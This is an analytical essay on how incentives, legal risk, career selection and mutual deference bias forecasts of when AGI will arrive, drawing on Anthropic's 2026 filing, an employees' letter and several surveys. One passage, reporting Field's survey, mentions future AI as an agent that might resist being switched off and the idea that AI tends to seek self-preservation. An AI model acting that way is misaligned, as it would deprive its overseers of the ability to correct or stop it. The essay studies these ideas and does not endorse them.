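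Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" for roughly what others call AGI. In an October 2024 essay, he described it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. The essay said such a system could arrive soon, and five months later his company told the US government that it expected one to. AI has probably met the Nobel standard in mathematics. But METR found that AI still couldn't contribute much on its own to the most important parts of model training, which suggests that it falls short elsewhere, with only months left before the predicted date.

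Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shortened his estimate and then lengthened it again, though he is often cited as someone whose estimate has shortened. He spoke of about ten years in autumn 2024, three to five in January 2025, and five to ten, "possibly the lower end of that", by August 2025. In calendar years, his estimate moved from around 2034 to 2028–2030 and then to 2030–2035. In January 2026 he gave about a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, which is more useful than his earlier statements because it includes a probability.

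Websites that grade forecasts can hide these distinctions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Amodei's code prediction, Altman's agents and Musk's 2025 date as missed, and Hassabis's range as pending. Only one of its five settled forecasts came true, a bet on a mathematics medal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of AI companies. But the site paraphrases the predictions, has no category for "late", and deliberately collects the loudest claims, which are probably bolder than average.

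### What insiders gain and what they risk

A forecast that AGI will arrive soon helps an AI company justify a high share price. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in December 2025, according to Fortune, and a valuation like that depends mostly on future earnings. Such a forecast also helps with hiring, since ambitious researchers want to work where the breakthrough will happen. Officials who think AGI is two years away are more likely to consult the companies building it, which gives those companies more influence over the rules.

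Companies also have reasons to name a later date. A company that publicly expects dangerous systems within a year will find it hard to explain why it took few precautions. Its safety policy may require extra work once it reaches a threshold, which gives it a reason not to announce that early. It may also want to keep its progress from competitors, as Anthropic's redactions show. Personal reputation matters as well. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei's reputation among the risks that the company described to investors.

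Under the original terms of its contract with Microsoft, OpenAI could have limited Microsoft's access to later technology by declaring that it had reached AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any such declaration.

The direction of bias in an insider's statement depends on the audience, so we can't infer it from the speaker's stake in the outcome alone. The same executive may sound confident to investors, worried to legislators and careful in a document that creates legal duties. Incentives also affect which facts a company publishes. The claim "eight times as much code" can be true and still be the most flattering of many internal measurements.

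### An interview remark and a securities filing

Someone who makes a bad prediction in an interview risks little more than embarrassment. But in the United States, investors can sue a company over a false or misleading statement in the registration document it files for a stock-market listing, usually without proving that it meant to deceive them. The legal protection companies often have for forward-looking statements doesn't cover initial public offerings.

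Zinner traces how one passage changed in the registration document that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026. In the original, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a large acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and wrote in the amended document that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and by "what we expect from future models". It said that it had not based this judgement on what it had observed from current models.

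The policy allows this because it applies if the company will "observe or expect" a doubling, defined as two years of progress in one year, compared with the pace before AI helped much. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to continue upwards. One day before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The announcement is compatible with this assessment because it is about where the research is heading rather than a single model.

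Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof of a doubling may act too late. But an expectation is harder to check and easier to defend in court. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a sincere opinion in a registration document isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, though leaving out important facts about its basis can make it misleading. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

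Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is therefore strong evidence that the company really expects AI to double its pace of progress, and weaker evidence that this will happen. It gives no date for AGI. No regulator has confirmed any of it, and the cover carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not passed judgment on the document's accuracy.

A made-up example shows why legal risk matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an executive truly expects AGI within three years. If executives who expect it would say so in an interview 90% of the time, and those who don't would say so 60% of the time, hearing the claim raises the 30% to only about 39%. If the figures for a filing are 80% and 10%, the same claim there raises the 30% to about 77%. Both results are the chance that the executive holds this belief, not the chance that it is correct.

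Filings have their own biases, because lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. Leaving one out can be expensive, while including an extra one costs almost nothing. By Nolan's count, about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing cover risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Listing a risk is therefore weak evidence of how likely the company thinks it is.

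A filing is also a sales document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company. On his reading, its core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it tells investors it will lose to rivals if that plan fails. Some readers will take a statement that AI is speeding up research as a warning, while others will take it as good news.

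### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter in which they asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development if necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The letter has since reached 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it.

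The joint statement is good evidence that many informed people take rapid automation of AI research seriously. Senior scientists at competing companies signed it, and a request for a brake is unlikely to be advertising. But its strongest claim about timing is that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". This claim includes no date or probability, and it describes what the companies believe, so a signatory with doubts could accept it as accurate.

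The comments show how much signatories could differ. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, wrote that the labs were "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Laura Weidinger, a Google researcher, began her comment with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity". John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed to make it common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Only 76 of the 1,171 left a comment, so we know even less about why most of the others signed.

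Unlike a survey, a letter records only agreement. If 15,000 employees could have signed, the 1,171 would be about 8% of them. Some of the other 92% disagreed, some never saw the letter, and some don't sign letters. ESPAI's organisers could at least compare respondents with non-respondents, and their respondents could answer "never". Employees also knew that their names would be public and, in some cases, that their employer approved. Colleagues may have influenced one another too.

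The survey of Anthropic's staff about Nobel-level discoveries by 2030 is better evidence of what employees believe, because it specified an ability and a year. A private survey of employees at several companies, with a clear definition of AGI and the option to answer with probabilities, would be better still.

### Whether to discount insiders or follow them

The case for discounting insiders is that they have strong incentives, their best evidence is secret, and their definitions are often vague enough to fit any outcome. People who doubt that AGI is near are also less likely to found or join a company trying to build it. The specific dates company leaders have predicted have mostly been too early. Seeing unreleased models gives insiders almost no advantage in forecasting ten years ahead, while the evidence that they forecast well comes from a period of about 18 months.

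The case for listening to company leaders is that during those 18 months they came closer than superforecasters, the public or most researchers. Anyone who dismissed them as salespeople would have made a larger error in the other direction. METR, which had no shares to sell, made an estimate from internal data that broadly supported what Anthropic had been saying, and the August report understated the acceleration. Neither result would be expected if leaders were merely inventing good news.

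The second case seems stronger for the next year or two, and the first for anything much later. Todd's range of six to eighteen months is narrow enough to plan around. Applying the same ratio to "AGI in two to five years" gives two to fifteen years, a range so wide that it adds little to the surveys. There is also no evidence yet that a ratio based on six-month promises holds for longer ones.

### How to test a new statement

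A reader can ask the same five questions about any new claim from inside a company. This table applies them to three recent ones:

| Test | Altman's goal of "a true automated AI researcher" | Jack Clark's forecast of AI that improves itself without human help | Anthropic's filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exactly would happen? | Not defined | AI builds its own successor | Research pace doubles, largely because of AI |
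| By when? | March 2028 | End of 2028 | No date for the models it expects |
| How likely? | No figure; "may totally fail" | About 60% | No figure |
| How have earlier claims turned out? | Agents late; intern goal unclear | Too few scored forecasts | Past accelerations noticed only afterwards |
| What does an error cost? | Some embarrassment | Some reputation | Possible lawsuits |

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, does best on the first three tests. But a single outcome in 2028 won't show whether his 60% was reasonable.

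Spending can show that people believe their own claims, because they lose money if they are wrong. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, several times what it has raised from investors. No company would promise that much just for publicity. But Anthropic is betting on high demand for AI, and that bet could pay off even if AGI is decades away.

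## Whether a shared community biases its members' forecasts

METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up on 5 November 2026. Within two weeks, the AI Futures Project, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the forecasting group Sentinel had all moved their forecast dates earlier. Their agreement is strong evidence that AGI is near if they reached their conclusions separately, but many people in these circles know each other, read the same blogs and charts, and chose their work because they already thought AGI might come soon.

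A community can bias forecasts by attracting people who already hold a view, by leading members to adopt each other's views, or by showing everyone the same evidence and making disagreement unpleasant. These processes leave different traces, so each is worth looking for separately.

### Who joins the field

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* attributes a person's forecast to their knowledge of AI and to other traits, such as general optimism. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to specialise in AGI. Experts should therefore give earlier dates than randomly chosen people would if they learned as much about AI.

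AI Impacts estimated the size of this bias from a collection of public predictions. AGI researchers gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, who gave dates several decades earlier than people outside the field. AI Impacts treats these gaps as rough upper limits on the bias, because specialists may also know something that others don't. It expects most of the bias to be among AGI researchers, because if a few hundred optimists leave a field of many thousands to work on AGI, the average view of those who remain hardly changes.

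The "bias of decades" that people quote from this analysis is therefore the most that selection could plausibly explain. That estimate also rests on a few dozen statements, and the groups outside AI were especially small. But the direction of the bias is plausible, and the bias affects most of the evidence, since 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers.

The same process could separate company staff from academics. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge University, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are probably more likely to work at a company spending heavily on them. He added that even if company leaders are too optimistic, AGI would matter enough to take seriously.

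Measuring selection directly would require recording students' AGI forecasts before they chose a career, then seeing who joined the field. A weaker test is to compare the forecasts of researchers who know a lot about AI safety with those of researchers who don't. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues did this and found no difference. But its respondents were ordinary machine-learning researchers, and people who work on AI safety full-time are much more strongly selected.

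### The survey of 59 safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders working on catastrophic risks, asked attendees by what year AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing the work better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used it. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median year was 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045.

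So every one of the 59 gave an earlier date than the median LEAP expert did two or three months later. The questions differed, but the differences don't explain much of the gap:

| Group | When asked | Median year | Compared with the safety leaders' question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders | February 2026 | 2033 | – |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | 2033 | Different test, also including robotic skill |
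| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, or about 2057 without the condition that AGI comes before 2100 | Easier because it leaves out physical work; harder because no non-physical occupation can be left out |
| Published AI researchers (ESPAI) | October 2023 | 2116 | Harder, because it covers every occupation |

Some safety leaders commented that robots would be the last obstacle, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. Subtracting two years from their median to match LEAP's non-physical definition gives 2031, about 26 years before the LEAP experts' date. LEAP's requirement that AI reach the standard in every desk occupation seems unlikely to account for most of those years. The comparison with ESPAI is much less useful, since its researchers answered more than two years earlier, and those asked about "every task" gave 2047.

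Selection alone could produce a gap of this size. About 73% of the safety leaders gave AGI at least even odds by the end of 2035. Suppose only 20% of equally well-informed people outside the community would say the same. If those 20% were eleven times as likely as the others to become safety leaders, they would make up

(0.2 × 11) / (0.2 × 11 + 0.8) = 73%

of the group, even if nobody influenced anyone. A factor of eleven would be absurd for the decision to answer a survey, where even a factor of three looked implausible. For a choice of career it is believable. Someone who expects AGI in 2100 has little reason to spend their working life preparing for it.

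titotal, the blogger who analysed LEAP's wording error, made this objection when the results came out. The organisers had acknowledged that their respondents were probably more worried about catastrophe than most experts. titotal pointed out that the same applies to dates, though probably less strongly. People who worry about AI's present harms and don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and they are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

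Another critic objected that organisers invite people partly because they share a set of ideas, give them essays by prominent members of the same group, poll them, and then report that the leaders of the field agree. He guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. One of the organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays, and that the results showed a wide range of views. The exchange was mostly about which risks deserve more money, and the essays took a clear side on that question, so the guest list is a more likely explanation for the early dates than the essays are.

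A third commenter thought the narrow spread might come from a more practical definition, one that covers 90% of roles instead of all of them. But LEAP's definition also uses 90%, and its experts still gave much later dates.

### How safety researchers differ from other experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, mostly academics. The survey asked how far they agreed with statements about AI, on a scale from 1 to 5, but did not ask when AGI would arrive. For "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", safety researchers averaged 1.86, academics 3.18 and people in industry 2.93. Safety researchers were also more inclined to think that existing methods could produce AGI, averaging 3.57, against 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry.

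Field found two clusters of opinion. People in one saw AI as a tool that users can control and switch off, and those in the other saw future AI as an agent that might resist. The first cluster knew less about AI safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research.

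Selection would produce the same pattern, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The survey also gave each participant one of four short passages at random, including a warning by a leading researcher and an ordinary news article that didn't mention AGI. None of them changed opinions much. A few minutes of reading can't match years of study, but if unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, we might expect the warnings to have had a clearer effect.

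The differences between the groups are very uncertain. About 10% of the people Field wrote to responded, and most of the safety researchers came through a single Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey. All nine of the safety group's published averages match multiples of one seventh to two decimal places, so they probably come from only seven people. The two clusters among the other respondents rest on more data, but they reflect opinions about danger and control, which needn't match opinions about dates.

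### When one forecast counts several times

Selection affects who joins a community, while deference affects what members think after they talk to each other. Imagine four forecasters. Ada has studied the question closely and expects AGI in 2030. The other three would each say 2050, but they respect Ada and settle on 2040, halfway between the two dates. The average of the four forecasts moves from 2045 to 2037.5. Ada's opinion now has 62.5% of the weight in that average, though a reader who sees four names would assume it has 25%.

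A forecaster who knows less than a colleague should usually move towards the colleague's view. But outsiders make a mistake if they then count the adjusted views as separate evidence. Forecasters could prevent this by publishing two forecasts, one based only on their own reasoning and one that also takes other people's opinions into account.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, complained in 2022 that people in the community deferred too much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders. If many people defer to one forecaster, they all adopt his errors. Garfinkel was mainly concerned with estimates of risk. He argued that Yudkowsky's record on dramatic technological forecasts was mixed at best, and that people who relied on his judgment should take account of his failed forecasts. Around the turn of the century, for example, Yudkowsky expected that his own small institute might build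 smarter-than-human AI by about 2010.

A community's influence on its members' forecasts is usually invisible, but Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has published a history of his median forecast for AGI, with the reasons he remembers. In 2021 his median was 2060, partly because he assumed that people in AI safety were selected for expecting AGI early. It fell to 2050 in 2022, after AI did much better on two tests than he had forecast. By January 2024 it was 2038, probably because of faster progress, and perhaps also because another researcher had changed their mind. By the middle of that year it was 2035. He has forgotten exactly why, but thinks it was at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around people who expected AGI sooner.

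Lifland's forecast date for AGI moved by 25 years. The people around him clearly contributed to three of those years and may have contributed to another twelve. The other ten followed a forecasting error he could check. One person's recollections can't show how common such influence is, but it affected Lifland even though he is a practised forecaster who knew this could happen.

Colleagues can also move a forecaster's date later. In February 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and another forecaster had been developing. That August he moved it to the end of 2029, around the time of a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt had just concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress that year was somewhat faster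 than before but lacked the very large jumps that had seemed possible.

Influence also runs between companies and outside forecasters. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) opens by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all expected AGI within five years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) listed the views of some company researchers among its reasons for an earlier date. It gave these views little weight, but argued that if nobody at the companies thought full automation of coding was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be evidence in its favour. This reasoning is sound, but it means that a reader who adds the update's forecast to the companies' forecasts counts some of the same opinions twice.

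People defer to others most easily when they are unsure of their own numbers, and some prominent forecasters say they are unsure of theirs. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%, while calling these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first described their dates as partly close to Kokotajlo's and partly close to Lifland's, then decided after more thought that they were closer to Lifland on coding and expected the later milestone to take longer. These examples suggest that a forecaster in these circles may arrive at a date partly by picking a point between two friends' dates.

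### The same charts and the price of dissent

Forecasters who don't defer to anyone can still make the same mistake if they all rely on the same source. Greenblatt's 2025 reassessment relied on METR's time horizon, which was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. The next spring, Kokotajlo and colleagues called the same measure the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, then described its "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to an automated programmer. If the measure exaggerates AI's progress towards real work, everyone who relies on it will err in the same direction.

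Relying on a common source is not a bias in itself, since astronomers who use the same telescope data can all be right. But ten forecasts based on one chart are about as much evidence that the chart is reliable as one forecast is.

The arguments that reach people may also be unrepresentative. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who runs Sentinel, raised this in 2023 as a reason for unease about very high estimates of AI risk, but it applies equally to estimates of when AGI will arrive. Suppose ten people look for reasons to expect AGI soon, one looks for reasons to expect it late, and each finds one equally good argument a year. After a year, a newcomer will meet ten arguments for early AGI and one for late AGI, even though everyone searched fairly and the two sides have equal merit.

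Readers are also more likely to come across early predictions than late ones. AI Impacts (2015) imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and who each expect human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Only those who expect it before 2050 have reason to mention it, so every prediction readers find is for before 2050. Surveys should have much less of this bias, because they also include people who have nothing exciting to say.

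Yarrow Bouchard made a similar complaint to readers in effective altruism, a movement that overlaps heavily with the safety community. Bouchard argued that people repeat guesses that AGI will come shockingly soon because they are more interesting than guesses of next century, so someone who hears forecasts only from friends gets a skewed sample. Bouchard had never heard a good argument for why the movement should prefer its own early dates to those of AI researchers and superforecasters, and urged readers to look at both. That is good advice whether or not Bouchard's own forecast is right. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI before 2033 at well under one in a thousand, which is extreme enough to need at least as much justification as the forecasts Bouchard criticises.

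The pressure against dissent is the hardest part to measure. An employee or grant recipient who thinks AGI is fifty years away might keep quiet, because that view makes their colleagues' work look less urgent. Comparing anonymous and signed answers from the same people would reveal such silence. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that researchers at the companies repeat their early dates in private, which is a little evidence that they are not simply posturing.

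Social pressure can be open, however. Mowshowitz told readers in November 2026 that anyone who didn't give superintelligence a meaningful chance of arriving in 2027 was making "a clear mistake", and asked why they had needed METR before they would believe the companies. He may be right, but a young researcher who disagrees can now expect a leading commentator to call that view a mistake. On the other side, Field mentions that people use "doomer" as an insult, which gives an academic who expects AGI soon a reason to keep quiet too.

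### How many independent opinions a group contains

Statistics gives a simple way to see what all this does to a survey. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate on average, and *r* is the average correlation between two people's errors. If *r* is 0, one person's error tells you nothing about another's. If *r* is 1, everyone makes the same error. The average of the *n* forecasts is then as accurate as the average of

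*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent forecasts. The formula works because averaging cancels out the part of each error that is personal, but leaves the shared part untouched.

| Correlation of errors | 6 forecasters | 59 forecasters | 1,714 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 59 | 1,714 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the 59 safety leaders are equivalent to about 3.2 independent people, and the 1,714 researchers behind ESPAI's HLMI date are equivalent to about 3.3. This equivalent number can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is 3.33, however many people respond. If individual dates are typically off by ten years, the average of 59 dates would typically be off by 1.3 years if they were independent and by 5.6 years if they had a correlation of 0.3.

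The formula also shows why it helps to ask different kinds of people. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.3 within the safety community and within a second group of 59 people, but only 0.1 between members of different groups. Adding the second group raises the number of independent opinions from 3.2 to about 4.9. Adding a thousand more people from the safety community would raise it only to 3.3.

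Nobody knows how correlated forecasters' errors about AGI dates are, because we can't calculate those errors until AGI arrives. Agreement between forecasts is a poor substitute, since people also agree when they are all right. Errors on settled questions offer a hint. In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on all four AI tests, so their errors on AI progress clearly had a large shared part. This suggests that the correlation between different groups' errors about AGI dates may also be well above zero, and that combining communities helps less than the example implies.

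### The AI Futures Project's changes of mind

The AI Futures Project is a good test case because its members belong to the safety community and publish revisions to their forecasts. The table gives its two most prominent forecasters' median estimates of when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
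| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | *AI 2027* published |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | No large jump in progress; errors corrected in the team's model |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | New model |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years sooner | About 1.5 years sooner | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner | Slightly sooner | New ways to estimate when coding will be automated |
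| November 2026 | Around 2028 | Around 2028 | Mainly METR's report |

The November entries are approximate, since the team as a whole gave a range of 35–65% for the chance before 2028.

The team moved its date later by three or four years within nine months of its most famous publication, which a group that only wanted to defend an early date would not have done. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also found that the measurable quantities in their own scenario had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update put this at about 75% by July 2026. The result depends on how the predictions are grouped, and averaging them individually in the February analysis already gave 75%. Still, the team published an estimate that made its scenario look too fast and preferred it to the more flattering one.

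The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, this period would start after 21 / 0.65 = 32 months and end after 33 / 0.65 = 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. At a constant 75%, it would start after 28 months and end after 44, running from August 2027 to the end of 2028. A scenario can therefore be clearly too fast and still be off by only about a year, if the pace is the only thing wrong with it.

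The November revision is harder to judge. In August, even under the team's most aggressive model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to imply a speed-up of that size. On that reading, the model had underestimated how soon AI would speed up progress, the opposite of the error critics of the community would expect.

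How far one report should move a forecast depends on how likely the report is to be wrong. If METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time when it was real and 15% of the time when it wasn't, its report would raise the model's 4% to only 18%. If the second figure were 2%, the report would raise the 4% to more than 60%. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3. The team could fairly answer that its old model was flawed and that 4% was too low a starting point, but then the conclusion depends more on judgment than on the model.

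The team checked its new date with several simpler methods, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on information from Anthropic. One extends the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report, another extends the company's figures on how much research AI has automated, and others use the recent pace that METR measured there. If Anthropic's progress turns out to be unusual, or if its staff overrate their tools, several of these methods will be wrong together. The team also warned that it had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors, though it thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

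### Sentinel, Patel and Erdil

Before November, Sentinel's forecasters estimated when AI would be "much better than the best human at every cognitive task". Their individual medians ranged from 2028 to 2050, with 2031 in the middle. A 22-year spread on one small team doesn't look like enforced agreement. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the group had moved its date to about 2028 by 19 November.

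Patel had expected superintelligence to be at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He said a major reason was how fast AI had progressed in mathematics.

If shared evidence caused these moves, people should cite it and outsiders should respond to it too, whereas if influence caused them, people should move soon after others they respect and end up near the same number. There are signs of both. METR's report contained information that nobody outside Anthropic had seen, so a reasonable person could have independently changed their forecast the same week. But most of the results in mathematics had been public for weeks when Patel wrote, and Mowshowitz thinks many people were catching up on evidence they should have acted on months earlier.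 If so, something other than new facts prompted them all to move when they did.

The forecasters are also closely connected. Sempere and Lifland have both belonged to the forecasting team Samotsvety, and Patel interviewed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that month about his own very early dates. None of the three sources (Sentinel, Patel and the AI Futures Project) checked METR's estimate, so they don't count as three confirmations of it. They were all reacting to the same autumn's news, and the people involved follow each other's work.

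Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, follows the same news and disagrees. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040. Epoch AI notes that he puts less weight on benchmarks than Lifland does.

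Erdil's view shows that someone can see the evidence of autumn 2026 and still not expect superhuman AI in 2027 or 2028. His case also suggests that the consequences of dissent are bearable, at least for someone well known who has his own company, since a host who disagreed with him gave him a large audience. Dissent may be harder for a junior employee of a safety organisation. Even Erdil gives a one-in-five chance to something that the typical LEAP expert, a few months earlier, would probably have thought much less likely.

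### Sceptics belong to communities too

Colleagues, reputations and favourite arguments may also bias academics and superforecasters. An academic who remembers earlier waves of failed promises about AI may find it embarrassing to predict an early date. Superforecasters built their records largely on questions with short deadlines, where it is often right to assume that little will change. That habit may help explain why they underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did in the 2022 tournament.

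The gap between 2033 and 2057 shows that at least one of the two groups is badly wrong, but not which one. The LEAP panel is the better guide to what informed people in general think, because its organisers deliberately mixed professions, while the safety leaders were selected for something closely related to the answer. The panel could still be wrong, because a small group that studies a question full-time may have noticed something the larger group missed.

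Defenders of the community also argue that the origin of a belief can't refute it, since someone who joined the field out of enthusiasm may still have a correct argument. This is a good reply to a critic who dismisses a model of AI progress because of who built it. It is less useful to a reader who can't assess the model and is relying on the forecaster's word. That reader needs to know whether the forecaster would have said the same thing even if AGI were far away, and selection and deference both make that more likely.

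The strongest reply is that most recent forecasts of AI progress were too slow, which does not fit well with a bias towards early dates. Todd recalls that many people accused him of falling for company leaders' hype in his March 2025 article on AGI by 2030, and that his numbers for the end of 2026 then turned out to be too low. If the community did bias him towards early dates, his benchmark forecasts were still too cautious.

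But most of the slow forecasts came from superforecasters, the public and mixed panels of experts, so they are evidence of a late bias in those groups and weaker evidence about the people with the earliest dates. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year, although its authors' medians were later than the scenario. It is quite possible that the safety community's dates were somewhat too early while everyone else's were much too late. Test scores can't show how far the same is true of AGI, because Erdil and Lifland could agree on every score and still disagree about how much work remains.
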